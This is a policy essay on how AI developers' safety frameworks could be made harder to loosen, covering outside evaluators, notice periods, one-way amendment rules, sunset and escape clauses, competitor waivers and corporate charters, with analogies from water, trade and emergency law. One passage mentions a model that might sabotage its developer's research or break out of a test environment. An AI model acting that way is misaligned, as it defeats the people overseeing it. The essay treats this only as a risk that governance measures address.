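It is hard to pay outside reviewers without compromising their independence. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses deploy AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. A reviewer with that much invested in evaluation may hesitate to upset the developer that gives it access.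 A company could reduce this pressure by paying the reviewer in advance for a fixed term and allowing only the trustees to end the contract early. Khan suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, the government might do such assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry.

#### Whether the company must answer

The directors should not be able to vote until management has published a reply to the reviewer's objections. No court would strike down a bad reply, as one might if a federal agency had written it, but the directors would have both documents before voting and could not later claim ignorance.

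The reviewer could also have the right to extend the notice period once, by perhaps 30 days, if management has withheld something the reviewer needs. This would discourage managers from stalling until the period ends, but would not give an outside body a permanent veto.

### Speed, secrecy and capture

The strongest objection to a notice period is that it keeps a bad rule in force until the period ends. A faulty test could hold back a harmless model for two months while rivals release theirs. Some changes can't wait, and a framework needs an emergency route for them. But few of the changes that loosened Anthropic's rules look urgent. Anthropic dropped its pause promise before the conflict it feared had arisen, so 60 days' notice would probably have done it little harm.

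A longer notice period makes it more tempting for a company to reinterpret a rule instead of amending it. Embedded evaluators are more useful against reinterpretation than against amendments, because they already check whether the company follows its rules. They can report a strained reading of a rule as a failure to comply.

Advance notice that a company will stop defending against a certain kind of thief could help the thief, and a draft can tip off rivals about a coming model. These risks are more limited if the company is going to publish the text anyway, because notice then only brings the disclosure forward by a month or two. Anthropic, for example, published its exclusion of sophisticated insiders the day it took effect.

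SB 53 offers a model for handling details that should never be public. It allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must generally describe and justify each one and keep the original for five years. Khan thinks similar categories in OpenAI's proposal are "broad enough to absorb almost anything", and wants a regulator to hold the unredacted version and someone to settle disputes. A company can do part of this now by giving its reviewer the full draft and letting the reviewer say publicly whether the redactions hide anything important.

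Capture, where a reviewer comes to serve the company it reviews, is harder to deal with. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have government power behind them.

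Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access, and METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and a reviewer who wants to stay may soften a report without being asked. These ties matter most when the reviewer judges whether loosening a red line is justified, and much less when it only makes sure the public hears of the change in time. If the developer publishes the draft at the start of the notice period, a competing evaluator, an academic or a former employee can also raise an objection that the official reviewer missed or preferred not to make.

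## Making tightening easy and loosening hard

An asymmetric amendment rule sends tightenings through the company's ordinary procedure and loosenings through a slower one, so that a change like version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy doesn't have to wait. In practice it could work like this:

1. The person proposing an amendment lists each change in it separately and labels it a tightening, a loosening or doubtful.
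2. Someone who didn't write the proposal checks the labels. An outside reviewer could do this, or any two directors or trustees, with the power to move a change onto the slow route.
3. A tightening needs only an ordinary board vote and takes effect when the company publishes it.
4. A loosening has to go through the notice period, the outside report and whatever higher vote the framework sets.
5. A doubtful change takes the slow route as well, unless the proposer can show that the new text forbids everything the old text did.

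The rule also has to apply to changes to the rule itself. Otherwise the board could abolish the slow route by an ordinary vote and loosen a red line soon after.

If doubtful cases default to the slow process, 31 of the 45 changes counted above in Anthropic's revisions would have gone through it, because they were not clearly tightenings. Only version 3.2 would have avoided it entirely. A company could reduce the burden by letting the outside reviewer certify that a change only clarifies the existing text.

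### Deciding which way a change points

The test in the fifth step compares what the two texts forbid, counting a required safeguard as a ban on going ahead without it. But in many real amendments, each text forbids something the other allows.

Swapping one safeguard for another usually allows something the old rule prohibited. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 standard so that models released to the general public still had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, but models for internal use or sufficiently trusted users needed access controls and monitoring instead. The changelog lists this as a clarification. Monitoring may well protect better than red-teaming when the users are a few hundred known people, but the change let Anthropic give those people a model that had not passed the old test. Under a rule that makes loosening harder than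 tightening, the change would have gone through the slower process, and Anthropic would have had to make the case for monitoring as part of it.

A package that both tightens and loosens the rules is easier to handle, because the company can split it. Of the five changes in version 3.4, the duty to disclose redactions in public risk reports could have taken effect at once, while the reduced circulation of unredacted reports waited. Splitting also stops a company from using a tightening that demands little of it to make a package look balanced. Anthropic noted that its previous risk report already met the new disclosure standard, so that tightening required nothing new of it. If a company insists that its changes only make sense together, the whole package should wait.

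Some changes tighten protection against one danger and loosen it against another. Showing unredacted reports to fewer employees makes a leak less likely, but it also means fewer people can notice that the company has understated a risk. A reviewer who classifies such a change by its net effect has to decide which danger matters more, which is the question the slow route is meant to settle. It is safer to treat any loss of protection as a loosening and let the proposer argue, through the slow route, that the gain is worth it.

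Replacing a fixed duty with a reporting duty loosens a policy, even if the reports are excellent. Anthropic did this in version 3.0, when it replaced its ban on going ahead without adequate safeguards with a duty to publish its reasons for going ahead. The duty to publish has some value, but it doesn't forbid the release. One critic's commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as giving up hard commitments in favor of arguments that seem reasonable to the company itself. The critic still thought it more honest to end the commitments openly than to break them silently later. An asymmetric rule would let a company end its commitments openly, but would make doing so slower.

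### Classifying Anthropic's weapons threshold

In version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. This threshold is a good test because people who read the same words disagreed about them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's tests and risks, shows the two versions side by side.

| Part of the threshold | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 | Direction |
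|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise | Loosened |
| How much of the work | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole path from design to deployment | Probably loosened |
| Whom it helps | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
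| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Tightened |
| Compared with what | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Clarified, perhaps tightened |

The last row could matter more each year. Without a fixed comparison, a company could argue that its new model adds little to what older models already provide.

Two hypothetical models show why the change is mixed. The first saves an expert team a year of work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but can't replace a leading specialist. The old threshold plausibly covers it, but the new one doesn't. The second can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19, so only the new threshold covers it. Under the rule above, a mixed change like this would take the slow route.

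In practice the loosened part will probably matter more. Models are likely to give weapon makers significant help well before they can replace one of the world's few hundred best specialists, so models that fall into the gap between those two levels will arrive first. The stakes depend on what the threshold triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) required the company, once the threshold was crossed, to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to share the most worrying threats with policymakers. Version 3.4 keeps these duties but changes when they apply.

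In the system card, Anthropic calls the change "a clarification of the intent" of the old threshold. It argues that the reasons it gave for earlier models not crossing the old threshold would also show that they don't cross the new one. But that would be true of any pure loosening, since a model below a low threshold is also below a higher one. To show that the change didn't loosen the threshold, Anthropic would need to argue that any model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one.

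Two critics rejected the word "clarification". In his blog post *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross. That overstates the change, because the new threshold also sets a lower bar for harm. He objected more convincingly to the reasoning behind the change, arguing that a shortage of leading specialists is only one of several barriers to making such a weapon. He thinks a well-funded state program might manage with second-tier virologists. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* pointed out that a model's failure to reach the new threshold doesn't show whether it reached the old one.

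Some evidence suggests that Opus 4.8 would have fallen below the threshold under the old wording, because Anthropic had judged a generally stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be below it. But Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on parts of two biological tests, and Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. This evidence is weaker for each new model. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 5.5 didn't reach its higher chemical and biological threshold, but it used the new version of the threshold.

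The original meaning of "significantly help" is still arguable. If Anthropic's staff had always read it as replacing a scarce expert, the new text only records their existing practice. But outsiders could not have known that, and a red line that meant something different inside the company than outside it was already a problem. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute with little extra work by judging its next few models against both wordings and publishing both results.

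### The Clean Water Act

The oldest working model with a detailed text comes from American water law. A factory or sewage plant that discharges into a river needs a permit that limits each pollutant, and regulators renew the permit periodically. Section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act, which lawyers call the anti-backsliding rule, prohibits certain kinds of limit in a new permit from being "less stringent than the comparable effluent limitations in the previous permit".

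The rule lists exceptions that let regulators loosen a limit. They may do so if, for example, the plant has changed substantially, new information has appeared that would have justified a looser limit at the start, or events outside the plant's control leave no reasonable remedy. They may also do so if the plant installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still couldn't meet the limit, in which case the new limit can match the level the plant achieved. Limits based on water quality have another exception, which depends on the state of the river. In every case, the new limit may not be looser than current national guidelines for the industry or cause the river to violate its quality standard.

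The exception for new information excludes "revised regulations, guidance, or test methods", so a regulator can't rewrite its own guidance and then cite the rewrite as new information. The same safeguard is attractive for AI frameworks because developers write both the rules and the tests. But copied word for word, it would prevent a developer from loosening a framework because a test turned out to be faulty, which is one of the best reasons to loosen one. A framework could accept a new test as grounds for loosening if someone outside the company has confirmed the fault in the old one.

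EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) works through several cases. In one, a plant with a limit of 60 milligrams of suspended solids per liter is discharging 100 and asks for its limit to be raised to match. The river doesn't meet its water quality standard, but new modeling shows that it would if the plant discharged 75. The permit writer may raise the limit to 75 but no higher. In another, a sewage plant has been exceeding its bacteria limit, and the state relaxes the standard the limit is based on. The plant still can't have the looser limit, partly because a revised regulation doesn't count as new information.

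The manual also covers replacing one safeguard with another. For example, a plant with a limit on the overall toxicity of its wastewater may find the pollutant responsible and want a limit on that pollutant instead. EPA says this is "possibly" allowed, if the plant has enough data to show that the new limit will keep the river safe. It suggests that the permit writer consider continuing to monitor toxicity in case something else is causing harm. An AI developer replacing a broad test with a narrow one could likewise keep running the broad test for a while.

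According to Thorme's *Antibacksliding* (2001), EPA adopted the rule by regulation in 1979, proposed to remove it in 1982, and kept it in 1984. Industry and environmental groups both challenged the regulations in court and lost, and Congress put the prohibition into the statute in 1987. Until then, EPA could have repealed the rule it had to follow, just as any AI developer can repeal a one-way rule it writes into its own policy.

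Thorme, a lawyer who advised on municipal wastewater permits, also describes how regulators got around the floor. Plants may be unable to meet some limits for metals such as mercury and copper, and the floor can stop regulators from relaxing those limits even when an exception applies. Some regulators therefore assured plants that they wouldn't enforce them, although Thorme says the Act didn't allow this. In effect, they waived the limits because amending them was too hard. An AI developer would be tempted to do the same with its red lines, and it wouldn't need anyone's permission.

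### Climate pledges, environmental law and trade

Under Article 4.11 of the Paris Agreement, a country may adjust its climate pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". The article does not expressly forbid a country to weaken its pledge, and in 2017 American officials and lawyers argued over whether it did so implicitly. Opponents of the agreement used the stricter reading as a reason for the United States to leave, and President Trump announced the withdrawal that June. Many things drove that decision, but the episode shows that a rule that allows only tightening can give opponents of a voluntary commitment an argument for abandoning it.

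Brazil got round the article less openly. Its 2020 pledge kept the old target of cutting emissions to 43% below their 2005 level by 2030, but Brazil had since revised its estimate of 2005 emissions upward, so the same percentage allowed more emissions. No international body had the power to reject the pledge, and it took a new government to restore the original absolute level in 2023. Anyone classifying an amendment to a safety framework should likewise check whether it changes the baseline for a limit, even if the stated limit stays the same.

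Environmental law has a principle, called non-regression, that protections should not be weakened. France wrote it into its environmental code in 2016, and the next year its highest administrative court struck down part of a government decree that had exempted some projects from environmental assessment. But the principle binds the government's regulations and not parliament, which in 2020 let sugar-beet growers resume using a banned group of insecticides. The Constitutional Council upheld that law, noting that the exemption was temporary and covered only beet. A one-way rule in an AI company would probably also constrain the executives well but do little to constrain the body that adopted it.

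The most mechanical version is the ratchet clause in trade agreements. Under the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, each country lists existing laws that treat foreign service companies worse than the agreement's rules allow. It may amend a listed law only if the change doesn't move the law further from those rules than it was immediately before. If a country caps foreign ownership of an industry at 30% and later raises the cap to 49%, it can't go back to 30%. A clause that only prohibited caps below the original 30% would let it go back.

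NAFTA, the former North American trade agreement, limited governments' power to require local spending, but Canada had exempted its offshore oil law. In 2004 a regulator acting under that law issued guidelines that made oil companies spend set amounts on research in the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. When companies challenged the guidelines, a majority of the arbitrators held in 2012 that the exemption didn't cover them, and Canada later had to pay damages. The old law hadn't changed, so a rule covering only changes to its text would have missed the new burden. The companies could also take the question to arbitrators outside the Canadian government.

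### Do one-way rules make companies promise less?

The main objection to making red lines hard to loosen is that a company will make fewer promises if it can't easily take them back. It may start with weak red lines, or refuse to add a safeguard it isn't sure about. Thorme advised dischargers to be wary of accepting limits they might never be able to relax, and added that a plant that installs expensive new equipment can be held to the cleaner standard it achieves, even if the rules later change.

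The harder a safeguard is to drop, the less willing a developer may be to adopt it. Suppose a developer thinks a new kind of monitoring has a 70% chance of producing 10 units of benefit over a year, and a 30% chance of being useless and causing a loss of 30 units. If a rule banned the developer from dropping the monitoring that year, the expected value would be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and the developer would decline to adopt it. If the developer could discover the problem immediately and drop the monitoring after a 60-day wait, the loss would be only about 5 units. The expected value would then be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, so the delay wouldn't discourage the developer from adopting the monitoring.

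Under a complete ban on loosening, mistakes also add up. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50 on some test, and a company estimates this figure several times with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10. If the company can only lower its threshold, the one in force is always the lowest estimate so far. On average it will be about 44 after two estimates and 36 after eight, even though the estimates are right on average. A company that profits from a higher threshold will tend to estimate too high, and then some downward drift is welcome, but nobody could rely on the two errors to cancel.

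#### Provisional commitments

One reply is to let a company try out a new safeguard before the one-way rule applies to it. Similarly, the EPA thinks regulators may freely relax permit limits that have not yet come into force, although Thorme warns that a court might disagree. Vietnam negotiated something similar in the CPTPP. For its first three years in the agreement, Vietnam could undo new openings of its service markets, as long as it kept them at least as open as when it joined, gave 90 days' notice, and preserved the new openings for companies that had already relied on them.

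An AI developer could give each new safeguard a six-month trial, during which an ordinary board vote could remove it. The trial shouldn't be renewable. A provisional safeguard also shouldn't replace a permanent one, because the company could then quickly remove the old protection by swapping in a provisional safeguard and voting it out.

#### Listed grounds

A company will also be more willing to commit to a red line if it knows in advance what would count as a good reason to loosen it. The Clean Water Act's grounds for loosening would apply fairly well to AI red lines, though companies could abuse each of them.

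| Ground in the Act | Version for a safety framework | How a company might abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The plant has changed | The system the safeguard protected no longer exists | Renaming a product |
| New information | Evidence that would have justified a looser rule at the start | Treating its own rewritten test as a discovery |
| Events beyond control | No one can supply a required safeguard | Counting a rival's launch as such an event |
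| The plant tried and failed | The company built the safeguard and it fell short | Building it badly |

In version 3.0, Anthropic gave up some of its later security requirements partly because it doubted that one company could meet them. Under a rule like the Act's last ground, it would have had to put the best available protections in place first, and the requirement would then have fallen only to the level those protections reached.

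#### Compensating safeguards

The other reply is to let a company loosen a red line if it adds something that protects at least as well. When EPA allows a looser limit based on water quality because of new information, it requires total pollution to fall, so somebody else has to discharge less. Regulators can check this by adding up the pollutants. Nobody can add up the protection from a content filter and a background check on users, so deciding whether one makes up for the loss of the other will always take judgment. An AI developer should therefore use the slow route for such an exchange, even when it looks fair.

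#### The evidence

No one seems to have measured well how much one-way rules discourage promises. Thorme's warning is a lawyer's advice to dischargers, who need a permit whether or not they like its terms. AI developers are freer, since even under California's law they decide how much to promise. The trade agreements offer some support for the objection. The CPTPP lets countries keep a second list of sensitive sectors where the ratchet doesn't apply, and governments use it.

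Anthropic's record is mixed evidence on whether one-way rules discourage ambitious promises. Its amendment rule made loosening no harder than tightening, and it still dropped its pause promise, so easy amendment did not keep its promises ambitious. Its promise about the goals in its safety roadmap is a soft one-way rule, yet the company still published a list of goals. By April it had met two of them and replaced one of those two with more detailed goals. But the policy describes the goals as achievable and as less than hard commitments, and a company worried about being held to its words would choose much the same kind of goal.

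## Using sunset clauses and emergency exits

A developer reluctant to bind itself indefinitely can put a time limit on its promise. A sunset clause ends a rule, or an exception to a rule, on a set date unless someone renews it. If the board lets a red line expire, the company may then do what the red line used to forbid, but if the board lets an exception expire, the red line applies in full again.

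American gun law shows how a protective rule can lapse through inaction. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many new semi-automatic weapons for ten years. A majority of senators voted for an extension in March 2004, and President George W. Bush had said he would sign one, but the bill containing it failed and the ban ended that September. Because the ban was temporary, its opponents only had to stop a new law from passing, whereas they might well have lost a vote to repeal a permanent ban.

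Gersen (2007), a legal scholar, explains in *Temporary Legislation* why a legislature might still want temporary laws. They are easier to pass because opponents give up less, but supporters have to find the votes again when the law expires. The advantage of voting again is that legislators know more by then. Gersen thinks temporary laws should be the default for newly recognized risks, where there is the most to learn.

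It makes more sense to let exceptions expire and to keep red lines in force until somebody votes to change them. Managers ask for exceptions under pressure and may regret them later. An expiry date on a red line would let the company reconsider it after learning more about the risk, which is useful because many of the risks from AI are new. But by then the company may also have a finished model that the red line would hold back.

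### Renewal by habit

Expiry dates often achieve less than people hope. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act and set sixteen sections to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in March 2020.

Emergency powers can last even longer. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it, and presidents have continued this one every year for more than four decades.

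In the late 1970s many American states set expiry dates for government agencies to force a review of each one. The reviews took a great deal of work. *Sunset* (Kearney, 1990) found that about a third of the 36 states that had passed such laws had since repealed or suspended them.

These cases are not a random sample, so they don't give a general renewal rate. But the surveillance powers and the Iran emergency both had supporters in government who used them and wanted to keep them. An exception that lets a company sell a model would have supporters like that at every renewal.

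One remedy is to make each renewal harder than the last. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of the members, and later ones need 60%. Ackerman (2004) proposed a steeper version for the United States in *The Emergency Constitution*, with the required majority rising to 80%. A seven-member board could require four votes to grant an exception, five to renew it once and six for each later renewal.

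South Africa also shows how a government can get around such a rule. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of a state of emergency. A minister could extend the state of disaster a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and it lasted for two years. A company with a strict rule for exceptions would need to make sure that no other clause, such as the officer's power to interpret the policy, could be used to get around it.

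### What applies if nobody agrees

A company can also schedule reviews without setting an expiry date, which is roughly how Anthropic's risk reports work. The reports come due every few months, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to withdraw a model if a report is late or the directors dislike it, so the model would presumably stay in use.

The default is the rule that applies when a review ends without agreement. It affects the bargaining even if it never comes into force, and Romer and Rosenthal (1978) explain why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In the earlier example of outside testing, management wants two weeks, the board six and the trust ten. Management makes the proposal, which passes only if the board and the trust both prefer it to the default.

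| Default if they don't agree | What the trust would accept | What management gets |
|---|---|---|
| No testing, because the rule has expired | 0 to 20 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 10 weeks | Only 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 12 weeks, the existing rule | 8 to 12 weeks | Just over 8 weeks |
| 20 weeks | 0 to 20 weeks | 2 weeks |

If the testing rule has expired, the trust's veto is almost useless, because the trustees will accept management's first offer of two weeks of testing rather than have none. With a permanent rule, they could have held out for eight weeks.

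A very strict default can be less protective than it seems. In the last row, the trustees think twenty weeks is far too long, so they would accept two weeks to avoid it. Such a default helps whoever controls the proposal, which in most companies is management.

Harsh defaults can also come into force by accident. In 2011 Congress and President Obama agreed to automatic spending cuts if a committee failed to find savings. Both parties disliked the cuts, and that was supposed to make them compromise, but the committee failed and the cuts began in 2013. For a red line, the safest default is usually to keep the existing text in force until the approvers agree on a replacement.

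### Exits that cost something

An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend a commitment without abandoning it. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) modeled these clauses for trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. Governments that agree to cut tariffs don't know which of their industries will later demand protection. If the agreement has no escape clause, a government under severe pressure may break it, and the other side may then stop cooperating. Governments that foresee this might agree only to modest cuts.

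Under an escape clause, a government can restore a tariff for a time, accept a penalty and then return to the agreement. Other governments can't see how much pressure it is really under, but accepting the penalty shows that the pressure was serious enough to justify it. Without a penalty, every government would claim to be under severe pressure.

The same reasoning applies to a red line. Suppose a developer always chooses the most profitable option, and one year in ten is an emergency. Breaking the red line would earn the developer 4 units of profit in an ordinary year and 30 in an emergency year. An open breach would cost it 20 units in lost business and stricter regulation, and would end the commitment for good.

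| Cost of using the exit | Ordinary year | Emergency year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suspends the rule | Suspends the rule | The red line never applies |
| 10 | Complies | Suspends the rule, pays and returns | The red line applies nine years in ten |
| 25 | Complies | Breaks the rule | The red line has a 35% chance of lasting ten years |

If the exit costs 10, using it in an emergency leaves the developer with 20, compared with 10 from an open breach. If it costs 25, using it leaves only 5, so the developer breaks the rule openly, as it would without an exit. Any cost between 4 and 20 would work in this example. In practice, nobody knows these numbers in advance, and the developer has good reason to argue for a low cost.

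World Trade Organization rules let a government restrict imports in an emergency, but they limit how long the restriction can last and let trading partners seek compensation. The government must first investigate and publish its findings. It can normally keep a restriction for up to four years, or eight with an extension, but must relax it gradually and then wait before restricting the same product again. Trading partners that don't get compensation can eventually retaliate. In March 2002, President Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on steel, planned to last three years. The WTO ruled against them, the European Union threatened to retaliate against more than $2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003.

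Red lines differ from trade agreements in who is harmed by a suspension. Rosendorff and Milner ask what makes an agreement last, and the parties to a trade agreement can compensate each other for a suspension. A red line protects people who never signed anything, and a payment can't undo a pandemic. An exit from a rule on testing intervals may be worth having because it keeps the rule in place, but an exit from a red line on biological weapons could cause the catastrophe even if it is open for only a year.

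### When a rival goes first

The most important exits in AI frameworks concern competitors. The table compares the waiver in OpenAI's April 2025 framework with the exit in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's exit depends on marginal risk, meaning the danger its models add to existing danger.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead |
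| Who verifies it | OpenAI | Anthropic, with outside review of the report in some cases |
| Who approves | The CEO or the CEO's designate, under the usual process; the board may reverse the decision | The board and the trust |
| What the company publishes | An acknowledgement, and information showing that it is still more protective than the rival | A risk report, with redactions |
| Lowest level allowed | Above the rival's | The safeguards Anthropic has promised whatever its rivals do |
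| End date | None | None, but another report is due within three to six months |

Anthropic's approval rule is much stricter, since the trust can refuse. Anthropic must also publish more. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with others, its report has to cover four further subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
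- how much the comparison affected its conclusion
- the benefits of carrying on
- what it did to warn the public and press for regulation

A comparison that "partly" justifies a decision adds these subjects to the report, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can still approve the decision themselves unless the comparison plays a "major role". The policy doesn't say who decides whether the role is major. The same two people will probably make that judgment first, and they can keep the power to approve the decision by calling the role minor. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board to approve every model above a certain level of capability, which would remove this temptation.

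The approval rule also refers only to risk reports. The policy sets no similar rule for the separate analyses Anthropic publishes between reports, which cover models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones.

OpenAI's floor looks firmer than Anthropic's, but how firm it is depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still have stronger safeguards than the rival.

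When OpenAI withdraws an adjustment, its ordinary requirements apply again, but Anthropic often has no stricter rule to return to because it dropped its pause promise.

#### Checking the trigger

OpenAI promises to "rigorously confirm" that a rival's release has changed the risk. It can test which requests a rival's public model refuses, but it can't easily see how that company monitors accounts or which customers the company has banned.

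A recent disagreement about Anthropic's models shows that this kind of judgment is hard even for people with inside access. Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay development apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold.

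Anthropic then changed its assessment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 securities filing in which the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear whether the company now has a "highly capable" model. Even if it has one, or soon will, its duty to delay as the leader applies only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one too.

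If METR and Anthropic can't settle this using Anthropic's own data, OpenAI will struggle to confirm much about a company whose internal data it can't see. METR now has access to both companies and, with their permission, could tell them whether their safeguards were comparable without revealing the details.

### Whether a lone pause achieves anything

The case for these clauses is that one company's restraint may protect nobody. If a rival gives away a model that will help anyone design a pathogen, a terrorist can use it, and OpenAI's filters mostly inconvenience honest biologists. This argument is strongest when the rival's model is just as capable and available to the same people.

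An exit clause that lets a developer loosen its red lines when a rival is careless works badly for dangers that come from the developer's own model. A rival's carelessness doesn't make that model any less likely to sabotage its developer's research or break out of a test environment. OpenAI's conditions don't distinguish these dangers from misuse by customers. A better clause would apply only to misuse, and only where the rival's system is a real substitute for the developer's.

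The main argument against these clauses is that every developer can cite the others as a justification. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that accounts for "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic can't avoid those risks, but the rivals who create them could, and those rivals can say the same about Anthropic's models. Two companies could each go ahead because of the other, even if both would have preferred to stop. Fortune reported that critics of OpenAI's 2025 framework singled out its competitor clause.

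Small adjustments also add up. Suppose one careless developer creates a 5% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and four others could each save money by lowering their safeguards, adding half a percentage point each. The first of the four to do so can say that it is increasing the risk by only a tenth. By the time the fourth does it, the total has reached 6.5%, so the same half point is an increase of about 8%. Each developer finds it easier than the last to claim that it doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk", yet together the four have raised it from 5% to 7%. To prevent this, companies would have to measure every adjustment against the risk on a fixed date, and count the adjustments other developers have made since then.

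Acting alone may not be pointless, either. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that one company's good practices spread, because recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in it. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, though he still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic has since acted alone to some extent. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It is too early to know whether its rivals will follow or take its customers.

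If a developer does want a competitor clause, the exception should end on a fixed date even if the rival hasn't changed anything. Nobody can recall published model weights, so an exception that lasts as long as the rival's model is available could last forever. A 75-day limit would leave time for the 60-day notice process suggested earlier if the company proposed a permanent change on the day it began using the exception. If the approvers then rejected the change or didn't vote in time, the original safeguards would come back.

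## Placing the mission in a charter, trust or foundation

A board can usually rewrite its own policies by an ordinary vote, including any notice period or supermajority rule they contain. A company can make this harder by putting the rule in its charter, the founding document it files with a state government. It can also hand control to a trust or foundation that makes no money from loosening the red lines.

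### What a charter can lock

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Delaware law lets a charter limit the directors' powers and require more votes than usual for a decision. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* makes some charter provisions harder to change than others.

| What the charter contains | Who has to agree to change it |
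|---|---|
| A statement of purpose | The board, and holders of a majority of all voting shares |
| A rule requiring a supermajority | The same, and the change must also win that supermajority |
| Special powers attached to one class of shares | The board, a majority of all voting shares, and a majority of that class |

Only the board can propose a charter amendment. Holders of a majority of all shares entitled to vote must then approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. These are two separate checks in a company with scattered owners, but only one if the founders run the board and hold most of the votes.

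The last row is the most useful for a red line. A company could issue a single share to an outside body and write into its charter that the red line can't be loosened without the holder's consent. The other shareholders then couldn't amend the charter to remove that power unless the holder agreed. A well-known gap is that Delaware courts treat a merger as separate from a charter amendment, so a company may be able to strip the share of its power by merging with its own subsidiary. Lawyers close the gap by making the protection cover changes "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

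A charter is a poor place for technical detail. Anthropic revises its safety policy so often that a shareholder vote on each revision would be slow and mostly pointless. Developers would do better to keep the tests and thresholds in their safety policies and put the rule for loosening them in the charter.

### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of such companies to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter.

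The duty to balance is loose, because a director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, point out that directors could weight the three interests equally, or give profit only 20% of the weight. Their concern is for investors, but the same freedom lets directors give profit 80%. Delaware's courts have offered no guidance on how to strike the balance.

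Under the statute, only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty. Members of the public have no claim against the directors, even if they are the people the stated benefit is meant to help. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be $7.6 billion worth for a private company valued at $380 billion, as Anthropic was in February 2026. If the company lists its shares on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough. Listing makes a lawsuit much easier to bring, but the plaintiffs would still be investors, and they might be suing because the company had been too cautious.

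The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but it doesn't have to show the report to anyone else. A charter can require more, including annual publication and certification by a third party. A developer that wanted outsiders to notice a change of course could adopt both requirements at little expense.

#### Dropping the status

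A company can stop being a public benefit corporation by amending its charter. Until July 2020 this took the votes of two thirds of the outstanding shares. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) reduced the requirement to a simple majority, both for dropping the status and for adopting it. Founders with 40% of the votes can therefore no longer block their company from dropping its mission.

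The new rule also applied to existing companies, so those that had relied on the statute to require a two-thirds vote lost that requirement without amending anything. A company that wants the old protection can write the two-thirds vote into its own charter, where only another two-thirds vote can remove it.

#### Why a broad purpose doesn't fix a threshold

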